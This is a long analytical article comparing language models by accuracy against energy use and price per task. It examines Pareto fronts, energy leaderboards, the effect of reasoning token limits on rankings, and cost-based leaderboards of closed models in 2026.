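The published margins of error, about three points, are the typical error on a single dataset, and with them all four ranges overlap. The average over all the datasets has a standard error of only about one point, but the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B is still not statistically significant.

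The order also depends on how the datasets are weighted. The published average counts six medical subsets of MMLU, a general knowledge test, as separate datasets, so they get two thirds of the weight although they contain less than a quarter of the questions. In the last column, MMLU and the other three datasets each get a quarter of the weight. This moves Qwen3-8B from last place to first and Llama-3.1-8B from first to last.

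The energy differences are clearer. Qwen3-8B used 1.7 times as much energy as Llama-3.1-8B on the same machine, and a 20% error in each reading could not explain that gap. The 5% difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B is too small to matter. Someone choosing among the four models could therefore ignore accuracy and take either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B.

Five of the nine configurations on the front are fine-tuned, but the energy figures exclude fine-tuning. Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B is about as accurate as the original Qwen3-14B (74.2% against 74.7%) and uses 0.023 kWh less per run of the tests. Fine-tuning it took 1.071 kWh, so it takes about 47 runs to save that much energy.

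### The circle rating

To grade the models off the front as well, Sudhi and colleagues used Concentric Incremental Rating Circles (CIRC), a rating that Mehditabar and co-authors had proposed in 2025. It puts accuracy and energy on scales from 0 to 1, where the lowest value in the comparison becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The ideal model has an accuracy of 1 and an energy of 0, and the rating depends on the distance from it:

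distance = √((1 − scaled accuracy)² + (scaled energy)²)

Llama-3.1-8B has a scaled accuracy of 0.797 and a scaled energy of 0.337, so its distance is √(0.203² + 0.337²) = 0.39. The largest possible distance is √2, or about 1.41. Five circles divide this distance into equal steps of 0.283, and a model in the innermost circle gets a 5.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Energy | On the front | Distance | Rating |
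|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9% | 0.022 kWh | Yes | 0.382 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 0.038 kWh | Yes | 0.394 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6% | 0.040 kWh | No | 0.425 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.1% | 0.060 kWh | No | 0.661 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.1% | 0.066 kWh | No | 0.744 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 0.089 kWh | Yes | 1.000 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 24.9% | 0.015 kWh | No | 1.001 | 2 |

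The rating is most useful for narrowly dominated models such as Qwen3-4B, which gets a 4, the same as Llama-3.1-8B, the model that dominates it. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B use much more energy for similar accuracy and get a 3.

The rating is less sensible at the extremes. Gemma-3-270M and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B both get a 2, though a hospital is unlikely to consider them equally good. Qwen3-14B is the most accurate configuration but also uses the most energy, so its distance is exactly 1 however large its lead in accuracy. Gemma-3-270M does no better than guessing on questions that mostly have four options.

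The scales also depend on which models are compared. Without the two smallest Gemma-3 models, which score between 25% and 30%, the lowest accuracy would be 40.7%, so each point of accuracy would count for more.

| Model | Distance, all 26 configurations | Distance without the two Gemma-3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.382 | 0.517 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.477 |

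Llama-3.2-3B falls from first place to third because two models that nobody would choose were removed from the comparison. By contrast, removing a dominated model never changes which of the others are on the front. Sudhi and colleagues tried other ways of scaling and report that the leading group stayed the same. This fits the example, where all three models keep their 4 but their order changes.

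### A front of small models in the German public sector

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models for use in German public administration. The models summarised documents, answered questions about texts and listed the topics of long reports, all in German. Four models are on the overall front:

| Model | Energy per query | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Teuken 7B | 0.647 Wh | 0.476 |
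| Gemma2 2B | 0.701 Wh | 0.625 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.773 Wh | 0.696 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.128 Wh | 0.699 |

The benchmark classes all four as small, although OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o Mini, a closed model. A front always includes the model with the highest score, so GPT-4o Mini must have come first overall. Gemma2 9B was fifth, only 0.003 behind. The leading models' scores were so close that large models had little chance of reaching the front by scoring higher.

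Dalerci and colleagues estimated the energy figures with a method that also favours small models. They used EcoLogits, a tool that calculates energy from a model's number of parameters and the number of tokens it writes, so a small model that writes short answers will always get a low figure. When Yang and Armour measured energy, they found only a weak correlation with the number of active parameters.

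Dalerci and colleagues compared the EcoLogits estimates with CodeCarbon readings for 31 runs of four models. The readings were between 0.3 and 9.1 times the estimates, with a median of 0.9. The largest errors occurred when models listed the topics of long documents, because EcoLogits ignores the energy used to read the input. Including that energy would probably raise the estimates more for large models than for small ones, so the small models would keep their places in the ranking.

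The models on the front change with the task. For listing topics, only Gemma2 2B and Gemma2 9B are on it. For answering questions, the front also includes two much larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Mistral Large 2.1. For summaries, it has six models and ends with Mistral Large 3, which used 27 times as much energy as GPT-4o Mini for a score only 0.010 higher.

### Leaderboards that list energy alone

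When it launched in February 2025, the AI Energy Score covered 166 models on ten tasks, including writing text, recognising speech and classifying images, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025). Each model processes 1,000 inputs on NVIDIA H100 cards, and the leaderboard lists the energy the cards used. Its star ratings are based on energy alone. It compares text generators within three classes, depending on whether they need a consumer card, one data-centre card or several.

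The project awards stars by dividing the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands. One model that uses a lot of energy can therefore raise the other models' ratings. In December 2025, eight of the 11 summarization models had five stars, although their energy use differed by a factor of up to 5.5.

A model's star rating also depends on when it was tested. In the class for consumer cards, AI Energy Score gave five stars to Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which used 18.4 Wh per 1,000 queries with reasoning off, but only two to Gemma-2-2B, which used 18.6 Wh. Gemma-2-2B was tested in February, when the highest figure in the class was 28.7 Wh. By December, a new model had used 81.8 Wh, which made the star bands for the December tests almost three times as wide.

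Of the text generators on the list, distilgpt2, a very small relative of GPT-2, used the least energy. It can hardly answer a question, so its low energy use, like that of the program that labels every image "goldfish", does not make it useful.

The ML.ENERGY leaderboard from the University of Michigan also measures open-weight models, and covers how they are run in more detail. Version 3.0, announced on 4 February 2026 in the ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026), added models such as GPT-OSS, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, reasoning problems, and results for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 cards. Chung, Wu and colleagues explain the results in their article on where the joules go. On some tasks, energy use differs by a factor of 300 between models, according to the University of Michigan's *AI energy use*. The leaderboard shows how energy trades off against time, but not against accuracy.

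### The energy cost of switching reasoning on

Yang and Armour could measure the effect of thinking directly because 44 of their comparisons used the same weights on the same machine with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points.

The benefit of thinking varied by model family. Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points and GLM models 12.0, but Qwen models lost 0.7. Eight of the 44 pairs scored lower with thinking, all of them Qwen models. This is partly because the tests cut off very long answers, which the next section covers.

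The AI Energy Score project reported a much higher figure in December 2025. Reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models that had no reasoning mode or had it switched off (Metz and Bass, 2025, in *Fortune*). Earlier versions of the article, including Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) and the reprint in The Star (2025), gave a factor of 100.

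The articles don't explain why the average changed, but one model's figure probably accounts for it. In The Star, a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1 used 308,186 Wh for the 1,000 prompts with reasoning on. In the later version of the article, by Metz and Bass, the same model used 7,626 Wh, and the figures for the other models are unchanged. Even spread over all 40 models in the test, the difference is about 7,500 Wh per model, which is enough to explain the change in the average.

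The old figure of 308 Wh per prompt was also implausible, because an H100 card would have to run at full power for 26 minutes to use that much energy on one question. By 12 December, the highest figure on the AI Energy Score leaderboard was only about 20,000 Wh, so the project had evidently removed the old figure.

The factors of 30 and 3.7 can both be right, because they compare reasoning with different baselines. With reasoning off, Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 66 J per prompt in the AI Energy Score test. An H100 at full power uses that much in a tenth of a second, so the replies must have been very short. With reasoning on, the model used over 500 times as much. The benchmarks that Yang and Armour used include programming tasks and hard mathematics, where even a non-reasoning model has to write a program or work through a solution, so reasoning adds to an answer that is already long.

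Yang and Armour compared each model with itself, with and without thinking, while the AI Energy Score figure also includes models that can't reason. Cutting off long answers also lowered the factor of 3.7, because it affected 17% of answers with thinking and 3% of those without.

The kind of average may matter too. Metz and Bass give factors of roughly 510 for Phi-4, 150 for the DeepSeek model and 1.6 for the larger GPT-OSS model, which was switched between low and high effort. The arithmetic mean of these factors is about 220 and the geometric mean about 50. An average that one wrong entry can raise from 30 to 100 is a poor guide to a typical model.

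Dalerci and colleagues found a similar spread when they compared reasoning models with other models of similar size on office tasks. The estimated energy was 14.3 times as high for Qwen3 4B, 3.7 times as high for DeepSeek R1 32B and 1.7 times as high for the full DeepSeek R1. Reasoning text made up 89% of Qwen3 4B's output and a smaller share of the larger reasoning models' output.

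## Mathematics and science questions: rankings under different token limits

Anyone running a reasoning model has to set a limit on how many tokens it can write. If the model reaches the limit before it gives an answer, most benchmarks count the question as wrong. A higher limit lets the model finish more answers, which changes its accuracy, but also uses more energy. Two models can swap places in the ranking when the limit changes.

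The limits in Yang and Armour's comparison ranged from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. When they reran four thinking models with limits of up to 128,000 tokens, scores on the 2026 AIME problems rose by 7 to 25 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last of the four at 32,000 tokens and first at the highest limit. For the last doubling of the limit, each additional point took 1 Wh of energy with Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 239 Wh with GLM-5.3-Flash.

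### Four models at seven limits

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, studied much tighter limits. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond (198 questions). Each model answered every question under seven limits, doubling from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 answers.

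At the 64-token limit, no model answered more than 1.6% of GSM8K questions correctly. The table shows the two best models at the four limits for which the researchers published significance tests.

| Benchmark | Limit | First | Second | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS, 48.6% | < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS, 79.2% | Llama 70B, 76.6% | 0.10 |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS, 92.3% | Qwen3, 80.2% | < 0.001 |
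| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS, 94.9% | Qwen3, 91.7% | < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | Llama 70B, 21.3% | Llama 8B, 13.5% | < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 512 | Llama 70B, 49.4% | GPT-OSS, 30.0% | < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS, 48.2% | < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS, 70.8% | Llama 70B, 67.1% | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 256 | Llama 8B, 7.1% | Llama 70B, 4.5% | 0.30 |
| GPQA | 512 | Llama 8B, 21.2% | Llama 70B, 13.6% | 0.03 |
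| GPQA | 1,024 | Llama 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS, 27.8% | 0.002 |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS, 51.0% | Llama 70B, 50.0% | 0.89 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. If one model alone is right on b questions and the other alone on c, then

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 6.63 means p < 0.01. On GPQA at 512 tokens, the published figures imply that Llama 8B alone was right on 29 questions and Llama 70B alone on 14. That gives 14² / 43 = 4.56, or p = 0.03.

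Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that rankings reverse on all three benchmarks at p < 0.01. But each test compares two models at a single token limit. Showing a reversal requires the same two models to differ significantly in opposite directions at two different limits.

GSM8K meets this standard, since Llama 70B leads GPT-OSS by 14 points at 256 tokens and trails it by about 16 at 1,024. The limit clearly matters on MATH-500 too, where Llama 70B's 19-point lead disappears as the limit rises. But GPT-OSS is ahead only at 4,096 tokens, and that difference isn't significant.

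Llama 8B's early lead on GPQA is even weaker, because its p-value of 0.03 does not meet the researchers' own threshold, even before correcting for the twelve tests. GPQA questions have four options, so always answering "A" would score about 25%, which is higher than any of the four models scored at 512 tokens.

### Who can answer, and who can answer within the limit

Models can score worse than guessing when the token limit cuts off their answers. Qwen3's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 7.7% at 256 tokens to 91.5% at 4,096, mostly because it finished more of its answers. Llama 70B, which writes shorter solutions, gained only about one point when the limit was raised above 512 tokens. On GPQA, the 4,096-token limit still cut off 59.7% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 0.5% of Llama 70B's.

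To control for truncation, Guedes de Souza and Panisson repeated the comparison on questions that all four models had finished answering. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS kept its lead on GSM8K and GPQA, but Qwen3 took the lead on MATH-500 with 86.7%. This suggests that GPT-OSS is better at answering MATH-500 problems within 4,096 tokens, while Qwen3 may be better at solving them when it has enough tokens to finish. The first ability matters more for an assistant that has to reply in seconds, and the second for a job that can run overnight.

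The control is less useful for confirming the reversals. Both significant results that the researchers cite from it are at 4,096 tokens, where GPT-OSS leads anyway. At the low limits, where the Llama models lead, few questions have finished answers from all four models. These questions are also easier than average. GPT-OSS scored 85.9% on the 71 GPQA questions that all four models finished, and 51.0% on the full set.

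The researchers also found 1,193 cases in which a model finished with a correct answer at one limit and a wrong one at a higher limit. They attribute these to "overthinking", but small numerical differences between runs or servers are a more likely cause. The prompts didn't mention the limit, and the models ran at temperature zero, which means they always picked the most likely next token. An answer finished at one limit should therefore be identical at every higher limit. Llama 8B, which accounts for 712 of the cases, ran on three companies' servers.

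Comparing models under different limits can be even more misleading. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write shorter answers. It averaged 68.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini-3.1-Pro at 54.4%. But the Qwen model could write up to 8,192 tokens, while most of the large models apparently had to stop at 2,048. One of them, Kimi, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved none of the problems.

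A tight token limit can also hide differences in how much models write. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) tests a method for shortening a model's reasoning. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 78–100% of the original models' answers, and the method changed average reasoning length by no more than 2.4%, because nearly every answer reached the limit with or without the method.

Evaluators can avoid unfinished answers by stopping the reasoning at the limit and making the model answer. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 was flat from 256 thinking tokens upward. Qwen3-32B scored 7.7% at that same limit when unfinished answers counted as wrong. However, a model may continue its reasoning in the final answer, which a limit on thinking doesn't cover.

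### Equal limits, unequal energy

A 70-billion-parameter model usually uses more energy per token than a 20-billion-parameter model. Guedes de Souza and Panisson used cloud services and did not measure energy, but in Hugging Face's fixed-length test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model used roughly five times as much energy per token as GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS could therefore write several times as many tokens for the same energy. In the next table, its token limit is four times Llama 70B's.

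| Benchmark | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS with four times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.4% (256 tokens) | 92.3% (1,024 tokens) |
| GSM8K | 76.3% (1,024 tokens) | 94.9% (4,096 tokens) |
| MATH-500 | 21.3% (256 tokens) | 48.2% (1,024 tokens) |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% (1,024 tokens) | 70.8% (4,096 tokens) |
| GPQA | 4.5% (256 tokens) | 27.8% (1,024 tokens) |
| GPQA | 40.9% (1,024 tokens) | 51.0% (4,096 tokens) |

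GPT-OSS is ahead in every row, so even the well-supported reversal on GSM8K probably disappears if the limit is on energy instead of tokens. A factor of two is enough to remove that reversal, since GPT-OSS scores 79.2% with 512 tokens. The factor of five comes from a single test and could be quite different on a busy server.

A token limit is also a poor measure of running time and energy when models stop well before it. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models on a medium setting used between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7–20% of their limit. Requesting a certain length in the prompt also controls output length poorly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 433 tokens when the prompt requested 256, and 735 when it requested 1,024.

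### Correct answers per joule

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues measured energy directly in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). They limited the reasoning of three models to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens and allowed a separate, fixed number of tokens for the final answer. The models answered one question at a time from MATH-500 and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Each cell shows accuracy on an H100 card, followed by the number of correct answers per megajoule (0.28 kWh).

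| Benchmark | Model | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 26.0% / 821 | 39.0% / 381 | 68.8% / 293 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.4% / 147 | 23.2% / 192 | 38.0% / 121 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.6% / 74 | 6.2% / 45 | 13.4% / 48 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 90.0% / 3,302 | 93.7% / 986 | 94.0% / 804 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% / 1,290 | 73.0% / 714 | 78.7% / 386 |
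| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.0% / 369 | 57.3% / 423 | 78.3% / 344 |

The highest token limit gave the best accuracy in all six rows, but lower limits gave the most correct answers per joule. The best limit by that measure was 64 tokens in four rows and 256 in the other two. Each row's best limit was the same on a second GPU, the H200.

Choosing a model was simpler than choosing a limit, because Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three and used the least energy at every limit on both benchmarks. The ranking of the other two is less stable. On ARC-Challenge, their accuracy differs by 35 points at 64 tokens but by less than half a point at 1,024.

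On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gives the most correct answers per joule with a 64-token limit, but at that limit it gets 74% of the problems wrong. The energy used per additional correct answer is a more useful measure. Raising the limit from 64 to 1,024 tokens takes about 4.8 kJ per additional correct answer on MATH-500 and 22 kJ on ARC-Challenge, where the model already gets most questions right after very little reasoning.

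On harder problems, raising the token limit can at first improve accuracy per joule. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* combines published accuracies on the 2024 AIME problems with energy estimates from a formula. The formula's average error on measured data was 12%.

| Model | Tokens | Accuracy | Estimated energy | Accuracy points per kJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | 33.7 |
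| Qwen3-1.7B | 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6,978 | 27% | 817 J | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 J | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2,048 | 2% | 131 J | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,515 | 15% | 312 J | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5,086 | 28% | 586 J | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8,145 | 44% | 1,363 J | 32.3 |

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the models solve almost none of the questions, so most of the energy is wasted. Doubling the limit to 4,096 multiplies Qwen3-1.7B's energy use by 3.4 and its accuracy by 4.7. Above 4,096 tokens, energy use grows faster than accuracy.

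The ranking of the two models also changes. At 2,048 tokens, the smaller model has more than twice the accuracy per joule of the larger one. When both solve about 45% of the problems, the larger model uses 40% less energy because it needs about 8,100 tokens, compared with 11,900 for the smaller one.

Long answers use so much energy partly because a model must reread stored data about all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 card with 16 requests at a time. Answers of 8,192 tokens used 4.3 times as much energy per token as answers of 128 tokens, so 64 times as many tokens took about 275 times the energy. Yang and Armour found a similar increase on loaded machines, where the last 8,000 tokens of the longest answers took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first 8,000. Stored data from long answers fills the card's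 memory, leaving room for fewer answers at once.

### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

A system can also use more energy by generating several answers to the same question. Majority voting keeps the most common answer, and "best-of-N" keeps whichever of N answers scores highest on some test of quality.

Extra attempts hardly help if the token limit cuts all of them off. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), ten model configurations answered 1,387 questions repeatedly. With 128 tokens per attempt, they answered 0.14% of the questions correctly on one attempt and 0.20% correctly on at least one of two attempts. A simple prediction that ignored the limit gave 28% for two attempts.

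Using a larger model can take less energy than drawing more answers from a small one. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, tried to improve a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on MMLU. Majority voting over up to 16 answers raised energy use by 72–177%, depending on the subject, but left accuracy in mathematics at 11%. Step-by-step reasoning raised it to 31% but used about 150 times the energy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 39% without either technique and used 37% more energy than the small model. The paper reports energy in kilojoules, but the unit is probably joules, which would not change the ratios. In kilojoules, the reasoning run in mathematics would have taken the graphics card more than a year.

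In *The Cost of Knowing* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026), the ranking of two systems reverses when cost is counted. All the systems tested were built on GPT-4o-mini. They summarised about 800 news passages, and a detector rated how well the summaries matched the facts in the passages. Best-of-4 scored 0.9169 for factuality, while an agent that wrote one summary per passage and revised some of the weaker ones scored 0.9103. After a penalty for cost, the agent scored 0.5217 and best-of-4 scored 0.5169.

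The published scores fit this formula:

score = factuality − 0.1 × (calls + tokens + revisions + time).

Each of the four costs is divided by the highest value in the same match. Best-of-4 ran alone, so its own values were the highest and it received the full penalty of 0.4. Best-of-1 also ran alone and received the same penalty, although it used only a quarter of the tokens. The agent competed against a copy of itself that used slightly more resources, which lowered the agent's penalty to 0.3886. The agent's win therefore had nothing to do with best-of-4 using four times as many tokens as best-of-1.

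Dividing every system's costs by those of best-of-4 puts them on a common scale:

| System | Factuality | Tokens | Published score | Score on a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.9169 | 6.32 million | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.9167 | 3.40 million | 0.517 | 0.701 |
| Best-of-1 | 0.9144 | 1.62 million | 0.514 | 0.812 |
| Agent's copy | 0.9132 | 1.44 million | 0.513 | 0.815 |
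| Agent | 0.9103 | 1.36 million | 0.522 | 0.815 |

The reversal is now much larger, and best-of-4 falls from first place to last.

The winner still depends on the weight given to the penalty. With the published penalties, best-of-4 would beat the agent if the weight were less than 58% of the one used in the scores. Li and colleagues say they multiply the whole penalty by 0.01, but their scores subtract the full penalty. At the stated weight, best-of-4 would win by 0.913 to 0.906. On the common scale, the agent wins at any weight above 2.2% of the one used. Best-of-4 is the better choice only for someone who would accept more than four times the resource use for 0.0066 more points of factuality.

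## Leaderboards of closed models: price per task in place of energy

Nobody outside Anthropic, Google or OpenAI can directly measure the energy these companies' best models use. Customers don't learn which chips processed their requests or how many other requests the server was handling. In the open models that Yang and Armour tested, server load changed the energy per token 6.6-fold on average.

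Customers of closed models know how many tokens they paid for, how long the answer took and what it cost. Leaderboards of these models use those figures in place of energy. One of the best known comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

The company's Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists their sizes and weights:

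| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office work | 91 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business software | 657 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | 132 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research | 70 | 15% |
| CritPt v2 | Physics problems | 40 | 10% |
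| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The cost per task uses the same weights, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* explains:

cost per task = sum of [weight × (cost of running the benchmark / number of its tasks)]

The weights keep AA-Omniscience's short factual questions, which are 3,000 of the 5,156 tasks, from dominating the average. The six benchmarks in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, make up 70% of the average. A coding task that costs $20 adds $3 to the average, while a factual question that costs two cents adds 0.3 cents.

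An agent usually sends the history of its work back to the model at every step, so it reads far more text than it writes. Providers discount "cached" input, which the model has processed recently. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began including cached tokens in its costs.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens during the tests and generated 275 million output tokens. At $40 per million tokens, the output cost $11,000. The input would have cost $226,000 at the full price of $8 per million, but only about $4,500 if all of it had qualified for the 98% cache discount.

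The cache price can therefore have a large effect on the cost per task. When Anthropic released the previous version, Fable 5.1, it charged $0.25 per million cached tokens instead of $1. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that this lowered the cost per task from about $5.16 to $3.76 for the same work.

### The highest-scoring models in November 2026

The next table lists eight leading models at their highest effort settings, which let them write the most reasoning. The Gemini figures come from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) and the GPT-6.2 models' scores from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

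| Model | Score | Cost per task | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | $7.76 | Neon |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 | Neon, Carbon |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | About $0.94 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | GPT-6.2 Sol |

The cost of GPT-6.2 Sol is calculated from the company's statement that it is about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's. The cost of Opus 5.5 is from late October, when the model's score was 58.

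Fable 5.2 is on the Pareto front because it has the highest score. It scores four points higher than Neon and costs about $20 more per task, or $5 per extra point. Neon scores four points higher than GPT-6.2 Sol, at about $1.40 per extra point.

On 17 November, the day before Neon came out, OpenAI's models held most of the places on the front, and Anthropic's and Meta's held the rest. Google's Carbon ranked third but was not on the front, so some setting of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models ranked above it, must have scored at least as high at the same cost or less.

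GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices are at least 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. If it uses no more tokens than GPT-6 Astra, it costs $5 or less per task and dominates Neon too.

The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and cost $0.98 per task. At maximum effort it scored 58 and cost ten times as much. GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort costs about the same as Opus 5.5 at low effort and scores 22 points more.

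Higher effort settings don't always raise a model's score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 55 at both "high" and "xhigh" effort, but took 8.0 minutes per task at "high" and 9.4 at "xhigh".

Costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's token prices at $10 for input and $50 for output, but the model's cost per task nearly quadrupled in two months as Artificial Analysis replaced benchmarks in the index. The cost rose from $1.67 in early September (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*) to $3.26 later that month (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026) and $6.24 after the October update.

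Replacing benchmarks can also change which models are dominated. At first, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 and Fable 5.1 scored 66, but Astra was cheaper. On 9 September, after the benchmarks were updated, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the two had the same score and that Astra cost about 40% as much. This meant that Astra dominated Fable 5.1 less than a week after its release.

### Twenty models compared on engineering tasks

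*Models Engineering Index* is less authoritative because it comes from a single developer, but it lists the score, cost and token use of all its models in one table. The November 2026 version covers 20 models and uses published results from up to seven coding benchmarks per model.

Not every model has results on every benchmark, and some benchmarks are easier than others. The developer therefore jointly estimates one effect for each model and one for each benchmark, then rescales the model effects to have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The developer applies the same procedure to costs and token counts on a logarithmic scale, where 1× is a typical model.

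| Rank | Model | Score | Cost | Tokens | On the cost front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.0 | 1.6× | 0.83× | Yes |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.3 | 6.4× | 2.1× | No |
| 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61.5 | 1.3× | 0.29× | Yes |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.4 | 1.5× | 0.89× | No |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1 | 3.4× | 1.9× | No |
| 6 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 3.1× | 3.4× | No |
| 7 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 56.9 | 1.1× | 1× | Yes |
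| 8 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 55.9 | 0.37× | 0.31× | Yes |
| 14 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.6 | 0.12× | 1.5× | Yes |
| 20 | GPT-6 Luna | 34.9 | 0.064× | 0.65× | Yes |

A model is on the front if it is cheaper than every model ranked above it. Neon is on the front because it has the highest score. Fable 5.2 is not, because it costs four times as much as Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra is on the front because it is cheaper than Neon, but Carbon, Opus and Sonnet all cost more than Astra and are excluded. Six of the 20 models are on the front, including the one in last place.

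Fable 5.2 costs about four times as much as Neon on both leaderboards. Its higher score on the Intelligence Index puts it on the front there, but here it scores 2.7 points lower than Neon (about a quarter of a standard deviation), so Neon dominates it. The developer gives no margins of error and warns against reading meaning into small gaps, so this is weak evidence that Neon is better at engineering, though the difference in cost is much clearer.

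Dominance settles only 57 of the 190 pairs in the full table and leaves the other 133 open.

Dividing score by cost can't rank these pairs either, because the choice of 50 as the average score is arbitrary. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scores 48.4 at a cost of 1.1×, which gives it a slightly higher ratio than Neon (44.0 against 42.5). If the developer had set the average at 20, Neon would have the higher ratio (23.8 against 16.7).

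Counting tokens instead of money reduces the front to two models, Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose tokens are very cheap, drops out because it uses more of them than most models. Astra costs about 56 times as much per token as V4.1 Flash.

### The cost of agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that comparisons of agents should control for cost. They showed that simple strategies, such as rerunning a model when its program failed a test, could match elaborate coding agents at much lower cost. Researchers at Princeton University later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which shows the cost of running each agent beside its accuracy.

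Artificial Analysis also publishes costs in its Coding Agent Index, where each entry is a model together with the software that lets it edit files and run programs. In November, Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task in Google's Antigravity. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored 58 in Anthropic's Claude Code, at $12.61 and $15.47 per task. Neon's one-point lead may be chance, but its lower price would make it the obvious choice of the three even if all had scored the same.

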